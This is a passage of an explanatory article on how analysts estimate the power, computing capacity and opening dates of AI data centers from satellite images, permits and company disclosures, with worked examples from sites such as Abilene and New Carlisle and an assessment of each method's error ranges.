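# How reliable are public forecasts of AI data center milestones made from satellite images and analyst estimates?

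## What is being forecast, and who makes the forecasts?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, that houses the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate program, needs about $32 billion of construction and equipment, a few thousand construction workers and around two years of building, according to Epoch AI's explainer *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that keeps a free database of such sites. Companies often announce these campuses long before they start operating and publish only patchy information about progress. Outside analysts therefore use satellite images, local permits and company statements to forecast how big a site will be, when it will start operating, and which company will reach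 a milestone first.

The boundary of a data center is partly a matter of choice. Epoch AI counts several buildings as one data center if they are near each other (within 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and have the same hardware owner or operator, even if they don't share a network.

### Why size is a number of megawatts

Floor area is a poor measure of how much computing an AI data center can do. One of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while racks in data centers that don't serve AI commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Electricity is a better measure because it limits how many chips a company can run and, being hard to get in bulk, largely determines where companies build. It can also be estimated from satellite images, because the chips turn the power they draw into heat, and the equipment that expels the heat is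 big enough to count from orbit.

Analysts state a data center's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt would serve around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the post that launched the database.

"Power" can refer to two different quantities. *IT power* is the most electricity that the servers, network equipment and storage can draw. *Facility power* is IT power plus cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overheads. The *peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is facility power divided by IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it at 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence from the site supports a different value.

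Analysts measure computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. To calculate a data center's capacity, analysts multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divide by the peak speed of an H100. They often don't know the number of chips and have to infer it from the IT power.

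Abilene makes a convenient example. In March 2026, with two buildings in operation, Epoch AI put the campus at 206 MW of IT power and 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That converts to:

- facility power: 206 MW × 1.4 ≈ 288 MW
- computing capacity: 5.04 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 255,000 H100-equivalents

Abilene thus had about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. The ratio varies by chip. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has only about 790 per megawatt, according to Epoch's late-November 2026 figures. The campus ranked second in the database by IT power and third by computing capacity.

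"Gigawatt data center" is ambiguous in the same way. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site reaches 1 GW of facility power at about 714 MW of IT power. Abilene, with 824 MW of IT power in late November 2026, was therefore a gigawatt site by facility power but not by IT power. Both measures describe capacity, and average use is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

### From cleared land to working chips

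A large building passes through roughly these stages:

1. **Land clearing.** Crews strip and grade the ground. Free, low-resolution satellite images are enough to see it.
2. **First structures.** Foundations and steel go up.
3. **Roof.** The shell closes, and fitting out continues underneath.
4. **Cooling and power equipment.** Chillers or cooling towers, rows of backup generators and a substation appear. Counting the fans on a chiller takes images with pixels of about 30 cm or less.
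5. **Construction completion.** The building and its outside equipment look finished.
6. **Energized.** The building has a working power supply and draws electricity.
7. **Operational.** The chips are in place and in use.

Satellite images show the first five stages well and the last two badly. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are difficult to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had also worked on Epoch's database, acknowledges that optical images cannot show the hardware indoors, but defends their use for checking visible construction and making broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are compatible, and a forecaster who wants to know when chips will run has reason to take Heim and Pilz's argument seriously.

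Analysts treat the last steps of a data center's development differently. SynMax, a satellite analytics company, forecasts construction completion. In *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, it cites "common sense and field observation" for its view that energizing follows closely, and it has since added drones with thermal cameras to check. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial dataset, lists "energized" and "live IT load" as separate stages, with utility filings as evidence for the first and chip shipments for the second. Two forecasters who give different dates for a site coming "online" may therefore mean different events.

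A big campus also opens in stages rather than on a single day. Epoch's March 24, 2026 entry for Abilene listed two buildings as running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but Epoch judged that they were not fully operational, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them. Light construction was continuing at building 5, and building 6 had no chillers yet.

### Size, date and rank

Epoch made three kinds of forecast in its launch post of November 4, 2025, covering size, dates and rank. It said that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would each hold the equivalent of 5 million H100s when complete. It said that five sites would likely cross 1 GW of facility power in 2026, starting with New Carlisle in January. It also said that Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), would be the most powerful AI data center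 of 2026.

Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right. The developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that it took ten or eleven, though the size was as planned. A developer can also change a campus's size without delaying its opening. Crusoe, the company building at Abilene, cut its Goodnight campus elsewhere in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. That would make a forecast based on the original plan too high for the campus's final size, without necessarily changing when the first building opens.

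Many size claims also come without a deadline. Epoch gave no completion date for Hyperion in that post, for example. A forecast that a campus will eventually hold 5 million H100-equivalents is very hard to prove wrong.

Claims about rank are the easiest to overturn, because they depend on every rival site as well as the one they name. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the largest data center by IT power, at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Within days, Epoch put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which moved New Carlisle to second place even though its own capacity had not fallen.

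Ranks also depend on what the analyst counts as one AI data center. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, together exceed 1 GW, of which about 500 MW serves AI. Whether Google has a gigawatt AI data center there depends on whether the analyst combines the campuses and includes ordinary cloud computing.

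### The forecasters and their business

American power plant operators report their construction schedules to the government, and the Energy Information Administration publishes them every month. There is no equivalent for data centers, and their developers often work through shell companies. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which turned out to be Meta. Private trackers emerged to provide the missing information, and most charge for it.

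Epoch is the exception. Its database began with 13 American sites, and by late November 2026 it covered 99, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch estimated on December 3 that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The wide interval suggests that outsiders have yet to locate much of the world's AI hardware.

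Anyone may download and reuse the data under the license in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), so an outsider can keep a dated copy (a *vintage*) and score its forecasts later.

Epoch still has financial interests. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $2.74 million for the data center tracker from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, plus $22.7 million of general support in October 2026. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose computing sites the tracker measures, though most of that work involved tests of AI models. Epoch also holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. None of this is evidence that the estimates are biased.

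SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers chips and AI. An employee said in InfoQ's *AI Hardware Tokenomics* that its core business is selling research subscriptions to investors and industry companies. The firm sells its data center model separately from its newsletter, and its sales team quotes the price. Outsiders therefore see mainly the forecasts the firm chooses to publish, which are a poor sample for judging accuracy.

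SynMax sells Vulcan, a platform built on weekly satellite images. The company pitches data on delays to people who invest in, supply or build data centers, for instance in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). Its figures also reach the public through the press. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* relays a Financial Times report based on them.

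Sightline Climate, an energy-industry data firm, publishes a free summary of its quarterly outlook and keeps the project-level data for clients. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) lists the intended users as utilities, developers, investors and equipment makers. In the outlook's first edition, Sightline Climate (2026) warned that 30–50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 was unlikely to come online that year. Cleanview, a small self-funded company in Colorado, sells project data to similar customers and to journalists.

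The five cover very different populations:

| Forecaster | What it tracks | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 99 sites, 20.4 GW of facility power | Free |
| SemiAnalysis | More than 6,000 facilities, with forecasts to 2032 | Sold |
| SynMax | 886 campuses, 372 GW | Sold, with some public reports |
| Sightline Climate | 777 data centers over 50 MW, 190 GW announced since 2024 | Free summary, full data sold |
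| Cleanview | 4,649 data centers on 1,567 US campuses | Sold, with a free newsletter |

The gigawatt figures in that table measure different things. Epoch's total is the capacity it believes exists today, and it lists a planned site only after construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. The SynMax and Sightline totals include projects that may never break ground. The figures can differ even for a single campus. Cleanview lists Abilene at 1,200 MW, which is close to Epoch's 824 MW of IT power multiplied by 1.4 to account for overhead. But it lists New Carlisle at 2,202 MW, far more than the same calculation gives for Epoch's 1,037 MW, so it is probably counting buildings that haven't been built yet.

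This difference in coverage led to a public dispute in 2026. Sightline based its warning on a count in which only about 5 GW of at least 16 GW due that year was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW in the United States, and that Sightline's list was weighted toward speculative projects from inexperienced developers. SemiAnalysis leaves such projects out of its 2026 figures. The objection about coverage is serious. The article also points out that SemiAnalysis's forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. This is weaker evidence, because a stable forecast can still be wrong.

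Data on delays is worth more to buyers who distrust the official dates, so companies that sell it benefit from that distrust. SemiAnalysis also benefits when its rivals look careless. All of these forecasters lose customers if they are badly and visibly wrong, which gives them some reason to be accurate, at least where their forecasts are public enough to check.

### Who relies on the numbers

Investors use these forecasts to judge which cloud companies, chipmakers and equipment suppliers will earn what they have promised, and when. Grid planners need to know which requests for power are real. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centers, on a system whose record peak demand is about 85 GW. If planners built for every request, the grid would be several times too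 large, and someone would have to pay for the unneeded capacity.

People who forecast AI progress also watch the same construction sites, because computing capacity is a main input to more capable models, both for large training runs and for the experiments that precede them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes construction as an early signal of how fast that capacity is growing. In late 2025, Epoch projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held, and its best guess was that companies would keep training in single data centers. If they do, the timelines of a few giant campuses matter more to these forecasters than total national capacity.

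## How do analysts work out a data center's size from images and permits?

Analysts first have to confirm that a large pale building is a data center and not a warehouse before measuring it. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators beside it, and a substation nearby. Trucks and loading areas along the edges suggest a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Knowing a company's usual design also helps. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, found a large patch of cleared land, and recognized the design of the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana.

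Most of the evidence about a data center's size comes from the same equipment that identifies the site. Epoch publishes its formulas, so anyone can follow the calculation.

### From fans to megawatts

Analysts start by identifying the type of cooling equipment, because a fan on one type can remove far more heat than a fan on another. An *air-cooled chiller* is a refrigeration unit in a box like a shipping container, with many small fans in a grid on top. A *cooling tower* removes heat by evaporating water and has a few much larger fans. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each, while the towers at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, have two each. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, hidden from satellites, but the cooling towers they depend on are outside.

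Next, the analyst counts the units and the fans on each. To turn these counts into an amount of heat, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a statistical formula that predicts one quantity from others. It predicts a unit's cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. Two formulas do the rest:

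- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* is included because power supplies and lights produce heat too, so the cooling has to remove somewhat more heat than IT power alone would produce. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* gives a rule of thumb that 60–80% of non-IT electricity goes to cooling, 15–30% to losses in the electrical system, and 5–20% to lighting and other uses. At a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, electrical losses, lighting and other uses would then add about 8–16% to IT power, which implies a cooling overhead of roughly 1.1.

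Choosing a peak PUE involves more guesswork. Epoch based its default values partly on published yearly averages. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, while Google averaged 1.09 across its own sites in 2025. The peak should be slightly higher than the average because data centers need more cooling on hot days.

The choice of PUE can determine whether a site counts as a gigawatt data center. Abilene passes 1 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, but would have 989 MW at 1.2. *Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report* (Chan, 2026) gives the campus's first phase an annual average design PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The developer's range could therefore put Abilene above or below 1 GW, although the peak PUE should be near the top of that range or higher.

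### A check in Omaha

The Omaha building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 BTU of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts. That gives:

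- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by 0.6%. (The conversion matters, since an ordinary refrigeration ton is only 12,000 BTU per hour. Using it by mistake would make the permit figure a fifth lower.)

This result supports the regression, but it tests only one step of the estimate. The permit confirms how much heat the towers can reject at their nominal rating, but not how much computing equipment Google has installed. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, and Epoch's default peak PUE for Google is 1.2. If the towers exactly match the load, the building's IT power could be from about 175 MW to 210 MW. It would be lower if Google installed more cooling than it needs.

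### Counting chips instead

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips a site holds. Epoch can then leave out the cooling and work up from the chips:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the other hardware in its server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often. Of the Stargate sites in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, only Abilene has a disclosed chip count, at 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building. For the others, Epoch projected computing capacity from the power supply and the trend in chip efficiency.

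Analysts have to interpret even the numbers that companies disclose. According to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025), each building can operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so a literal reading gives 3.6 million chips per building. If the phrase instead refers to GB200s, which are packages of two B200 chips, the total would be 100,000. In Epoch's experience, people in the industry who use this phrase usually mean 50,000 individual B200 chips.

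The power figures support Epoch's reading. Epoch AI's *Records* lists 100,800 chips for a pair of Abilene's later buildings, which is 50,400 chips, or exactly 700 racks, per building. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, or about 2.04 kW per chip, including the chip's share of power for other IT equipment. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need around 204 MW of IT power, well above the 150 MW per building implied by Crusoe's total for the campus.

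The chip count also gives the building's computing capacity. Epoch's figures imply a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second for each of these chips. That is half the number Nvidia normally advertises, because the advertised speed assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping part of the arithmetic that most large training runs don't use. For one building:

- 50,400 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 2.52 × 10²⁰ operations per second
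- 2.52 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 127,000 H100-equivalents

At most sites the analyst knows neither the type nor the number of chips. Epoch then has to start from IT power and divide:

- number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of the bare chip, and the server overhead accounts for the power used by the rest of the server. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. With that factor, a building with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1 kW each.

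Analysts infer the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. Epoch assumes, for example, that a Google data center operating in early 2026 holds a mix of the sixth and seventh generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip. An error in estimated IT power causes a proportional error in the number of chips, and a wrong guess about chip type can add to or partly cancel the resulting error in computing capacity.

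### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene. Some were reported directly, and others came from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value rather than averaging them. The middle of the range is about 165 MW, so Epoch evidently gave the high estimates little weight.

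Public evidence suggests this was a sensible choice. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* describes a 1.2 GW campus, or 150 MW for each of eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* mentions two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW, which add up to the same total. The same page puts each building at 103 MW of IT power, or 144 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The resulting figures of 150 MW and 144 MW per building are both within 3 MW of Epoch's choice.

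To reconcile the figures, an analyst has to know which kind of power each one measures. insideHPC's report on the expansion gives more than 200 MW for the first two buildings and 1.2 GW for all eight, but four pairs of buildings at 200 MW would total only 800 MW. The likelier explanation for the gap is that the 200 MW is IT power and the 1.2 GW is facility power. The other possibility is that the six later buildings are much larger, at about 167 MW each.

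A statement from Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, supports that explanation. In September 2026, an executive told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, "representing 618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity". Epoch AI points out that this is exactly 103 MW per building, the IT power figure Crusoe reported earlier. The buildings are evidently about the same size.

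It is less clear how much more Oracle's number confirms. Oracle doesn't operate the buildings, so its figure may come from the same design documents as Crusoe's. If so, the match confirms that Epoch read the number correctly but is little evidence of how much power the equipment can draw in practice. The six original estimates are also weaker evidence if they aren't independent, and a substation, a press release and a permit for the same campus may all be based on one engineering plan.

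### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI's published error figures justify a more modest claim than the one it made when it launched the database, that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

The product specifications are consistent with a true cooling capacity anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Fan speed, for example, affects capacity but isn't visible in a still image. Epoch AI reports that it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, one of which appears to be Omaha. Where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

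Nearly perfect results at two sites are encouraging, but two is a small sample. Some of the reference values behind the 77–118% range are themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. Epoch also tuned the model using the reference data, and acknowledges that the largest error was higher before tuning. The range therefore shows how closely the model fits sites used to tune it, and errors at a new site are likely to be larger.

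Epoch also expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range would be a factor of about 1.7, or 60 to 167 MW.

These margins are wide compared with the distinctions people draw from the estimates. If an estimate puts a site at exactly 1 GW of facility power, the 80% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.4 GW, even with the right peak PUE. Without other evidence, the chance that the site has passed 1 GW is close to 50%.

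xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, shows how wide the range can get. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published expectation of 300 MW. The range contained the expected value, but it would also have contained a value 50% higher.

The substations there were a better guide. The local utility had labeled one of them on a satellite image as a future 150 MW substation. A newer one elsewhere on the site was about the same size, which suggested it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement of a further 150 MW for xAI fits that inference. This was an easy case, though, because the analyst could compare the new substation with one of known capacity on the same site.

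Analysts could test the cooling model more rigorously by applying it unchanged to new sites and comparing its estimates with figures that companies disclose later. A company filing has since allowed such a check on Colossus 2. Abilene is less useful as a test because Epoch already had Crusoe's figure when Oracle's became available.

### Where the method goes wrong

Analysts can overestimate a building's power capacity if they misidentify its cooling equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 GW for one building. Epoch AI judged this unrealistic for a building of that size, which prompted a second look, and later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. These blow air over coils instead of evaporating water, so a fan of a given size removes much less heat than one in a cooling tower. A smaller error,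 such as a 40% overestimate, might have gone unnoticed.

Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch's model doesn't cover it. Such a building can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as more power goes into each rack. For now, estimates for these buildings have to rely on permits, company statements and comparisons with similar sites. This gap is significant because Amazon owns so much AI computing.

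Developers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Operators have often installed enough generators to carry the whole data center, so analysts can use their total capacity to estimate facility power. Epoch warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for only part of their load. At Abilene, Crusoe built a 350 MW gas plant, partly to use gas instead of diesel for long-term backup. An analyst who assumed that the plant could carry the full load would have estimated the 1.2 GW campus at 350 MW, less than a third of its size.

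Permits also describe plans, which can go out of date. Images of installed cooling equipment are better evidence of what exists now, although estimates based on them have wider error bars. Before construction starts, permits may be the only evidence, and some local governments don't put them online.

Analysts can estimate a data center's power correctly and still be far off on its computing capacity if they guess wrong about the chips. New Carlisle has much less computing capacity per megawatt than Abilene, so assigning one site's chips to the other would change its estimated computing capacity by more than a third, with no change in power. The database marks whether each chip type and count is a company disclosure or an estimate, which is worth checking before using the numbers.

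Analysts sometimes infer a chip type from slight evidence. At Abilene, Epoch AI noticed that some later buildings had slightly larger chillers than the first ones, though the building design was the same. It inferred that these buildings held the same number of servers, each drawing slightly more power, which would fit Nvidia's newer B300 chip. The timing also fit, since B300 sales were rising. The inference is reasonable but less certain than a disclosure.

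A November 2026 revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows how much chip assumptions can matter. Projected power for a Huawei site at Horinger, China, rose slightly, from 346 to 351 MW, but projected computing capacity fell 16%, from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch had changed its view of which chips Huawei would install there, and how many.

Analysts can overestimate a site's AI capacity by counting buildings that aren't for AI. Epoch AI originally counted five ordinary Meta data centers and a tent-like structure as part of the AI capacity of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio. An industry expert who knew the project corrected this in April 2026. The correction cut the projected total from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch's *Changelog*. Better satellite images would probably not have helped, because the mistake was about what Meta was using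 the buildings for.

### Predicting power from floor area

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method that doesn't require a view of the cooling equipment. For *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, they assembled data on 2,132 American sites. They had power capacities for 1,795 of them and trained a machine-learning model to estimate the capacity of the other 337 from floor area, climate, the regional grid, and whether the site was a hyperscale facility. Floor area accounted for 76% of the total importance assigned to the model's inputs.

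The model accounted for about 77% of the variation between sites (R² = 0.77), but it tended to underestimate.

A later study tested the approach much harder. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, narrowed the sample to 403 hyperscale sites with a median capacity of 36 MW. They trained the model on some sites and tested it on others, choosing the test sites in several ways:

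| Sites kept back for testing | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One random 15% of sites | 0.81 | 8.1 MW |
| Random 15%, repeated many times | 0.49 | 10.4 MW |
| All sites in a regional grid | 0.67 | 12.3 MW |
| All sites in a state | 0.61 | 11.8 MW |
| All sites in a type of climate | 0.28 | 13.5 MW |

The model's excellent result on the single random split was partly luck, as repeating the exercise with other random splits shows. The researchers consider the climate test the right guide to how the model would do somewhere unfamiliar, and on that test it accounts for only 28% of the variation. Its average error of 8 to 14 MW is also large compared with the median site's 36 MW. This hardly mattered for their purpose, because only six of the 403 sites lacked a power figure, and leaving those out changed the national totals by about 1%.

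More fundamentally, the method can underestimate power at the biggest AI campuses, which have a higher power density than ordinary data centers. The first two buildings at Abilene total 980,000 square feet, or about 45,500 square meters each. At the later study's hyperscale average of about 1,600 watts of facility power per square meter, the estimate is 73 MW per building, about half of the 144 MW that Epoch's figures imply. The 2024 study's average of 91.75 watts per square foot gives 45 MW. A model trained on ordinary cloud data centers has few examples of buildings this dense, and floor area alone doesn't distinguish them.

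Analysts can detect that difference with the cooling method, because a denser building needs more equipment to remove its heat. This is a strong reason to prefer the method for AI data centers, even though the published accuracy figures can't be compared fairly, because Guidi and colleagues tested their model on sites it hadn't seen, while Epoch's range of 77–118% comes from sites it used for tuning. Floor area is still a useful check on the cooling estimate. At Fairwater, the size of the building made the 1.5 GW figure look wrong.

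## How do they work out when it will be running?

Analysts can use cooling equipment to estimate how big a data center is, but not when it will start running. The last jobs before opening (installing racks, networking them, and testing the power and cooling) happen mostly indoors, after the outside looks finished. Analysts therefore date something they can see, such as a finished roof, and add the time similar buildings took to go from that point to operation. They revise the estimate when they get better evidence.

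### What images can date

The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images with pixels ten meters across. Low-resolution images of a given site are available roughly every three days, according to Epoch AI, though clouds spoil some. Analysts can use them to date land clearing and the arrival of a new building quite closely. They need sharper images to see generators and chillers, and those come at irregular intervals. Recent sharp images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch's page for Abilene lists only five sharp images, the latest from July 27, 2026. If a chiller is missing from one image and present in another three months later, the analyst knows only that it was installed sometime in between.

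The Federation's report includes two case studies. In the first, the author, a trained imagery analyst, compared images of a 100 MW site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates with announcements by its developer, Khazna Data Centers. The images run from May 2024 to November 2025 and came from free sources.

Khazna's first claim was accurate. It announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the site's outline and a dark line of disturbed earth. On April 21, 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that the foundations weren't finished, and the visible steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase.

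Khazna had also said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The images rule that out, since the roof was still unfinished on November 13, 2025. By April 2025 the company had started giving December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase". The Federation considers this much more realistic, noting that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. But the images are much weaker evidence for the new date than against the old one, because a roof unfinished in late 2025 is compatible with many opening dates in 2026 or 2027.

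The other case study covers xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which was already running. The author used it to practice identifying equipment, mainly in one image from October 19, 2025, and checked the results against permits and the local utility's statements. Outdoor equipment was easy to count. Aerial photographs had shown 35 gas turbines by April 2025, when the available permits covered 15, and the October image shows 12. Timing was harder to work out, because the new substation was visible but only the utility's statement gave the fall date when its power was due. An area beside the working data center was apparently being used for storage or construction, so signs of building work don't prove that a site is idle.

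Ajman was chosen because it was well documented, and Colossus because it was complete. Two sites chosen this way can't establish how often analysts get an opening date right.

### The 150-day rule

Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch defers the date until there is evidence of both.

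Epoch can more easily use satellite images to justify a later date than an earlier one, because the images can show that a generator is missing but not that work indoors is going unusually quickly. Epoch would have to learn about fast indoor work from the company or another source.

Epoch treats the 150 days as a starting point. It has estimated dates for Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana one batch of buildings at a time, and other evidence changed the estimate for every batch after the first.

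### New Carlisle, batch by batch

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives the reasoning behind each date. The third column below applies the 150-day rule mechanically, for comparison.

| Buildings | Roof finished | Roof + 150 days | Epoch's operating date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | By May 10, 2025 | October 7, 2025 | December 23, 2025 |
| 12–16 | By September 26, 2025 | February 23, 2026 | March 23, 2026 |
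| 17–18 | Assumed late January 2026 | Late June 2026 | October 19, 2026 |
| 19–32 | Not yet built | – | March 17, 2028 |

Epoch estimated that buildings 1–7 started running on June 23, 2025, because all their roofs had been complete for more than five months. In October the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with all seven buildings being in use. This confirms that they were running by October, but not that they started in June.

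The same statement is good evidence that Epoch was right to defer **buildings 8–11**. Under the 150-day rule alone, Epoch would have listed them as running by October 7, ten days before a chip count that was too low to include them. Crews were still installing generators there in late September. Epoch listed the four buildings as operational on December 23, when the generators and rooftop chimneys looked complete and more than seven months had passed since the last roof closed.

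Epoch estimated the start date for **buildings 12–16** by comparing them with earlier buildings. A few generators still looked incomplete on February 9, 2026, so Epoch ruled out operation by then. It chose March 23 based on how long earlier buildings had taken to start running from the stage that buildings 12–16 had reached in December 2025. That three-month gap matches the time between the September image of buildings 8–11, which showed generators being installed, and the December image. But buildings 8–11 could have started at any time between those images, or after the second one, and any error in their date carries over to the estimate for buildings 12–16.

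The estimate for **buildings 17–18** has more steps. Their roofs were almost complete on December 23, 2025, so Epoch allowed one more month for the roofs and then five for the interior, which gave late June 2026. An image from June 3 showed generators and cooling units still under construction around the buildings, so Epoch added four months for finishing and commissioning them (testing the installed systems before use). This moved the estimate to October 19.

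The four months are a judgment, and the starting point was slightly too early. In its February 9 entry, Epoch mentions continuing roof work on both buildings, at least two weeks after the assumed finish. The extra allowance probably covers an error of that size. Still, the latest high-resolution image on the page is from June 3, so Epoch had no sharp picture of the finished buildings when it added their 127 MW to the site's operating total.

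**Buildings 19–32** had no roofs yet in May 2026, but Epoch reports that the foundations of several buildings and a substation were visible. Buildings 1–16 took one year and ten months to go from a similar state to operation, and adding that to May 2026 gives March 2028. The expected power comes from an air-quality permit also filed in May 2026.

Epoch's page is inconsistent about the starting point. Its entry for June 3, 2026 describes the land for buildings 19–32 as bare, with no foundations visible. If that entry is correct, the starting point was later than May, and the forecast date should be later by the same amount.

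The new phase will also probably open in stages, which a single date doesn't show. Buildings 1–16 started in three batches between June 2025 and March 2026, and the first seven were running about 13 months after the reference point. If the new phase followed the same pattern, part of it would open around the middle of 2027. A forecast of when New Carlisle will next expand should therefore give an earlier date than a forecast of when the expansion will be finished.

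### How Abilene's dates moved

More evidence is public at Abilene, and it has moved Epoch's estimates in both directions.

Epoch AI estimated that building 1 began running on September 26, 2025, because Oracle had begun delivering racks in June and Epoch thought three months was long enough to fill the building. A satellite image supported this estimate, showing cars in neat rows beside building 1 while building 2 still had trucks and construction equipment around it. For building 2, Epoch used December 24, 2025, the expected completion date for four data halls and an office in a filing with the Texas licensing department. Images were consistent with that date, since building 2 looked unfinished in September and as finished as building 1 by mid-January.

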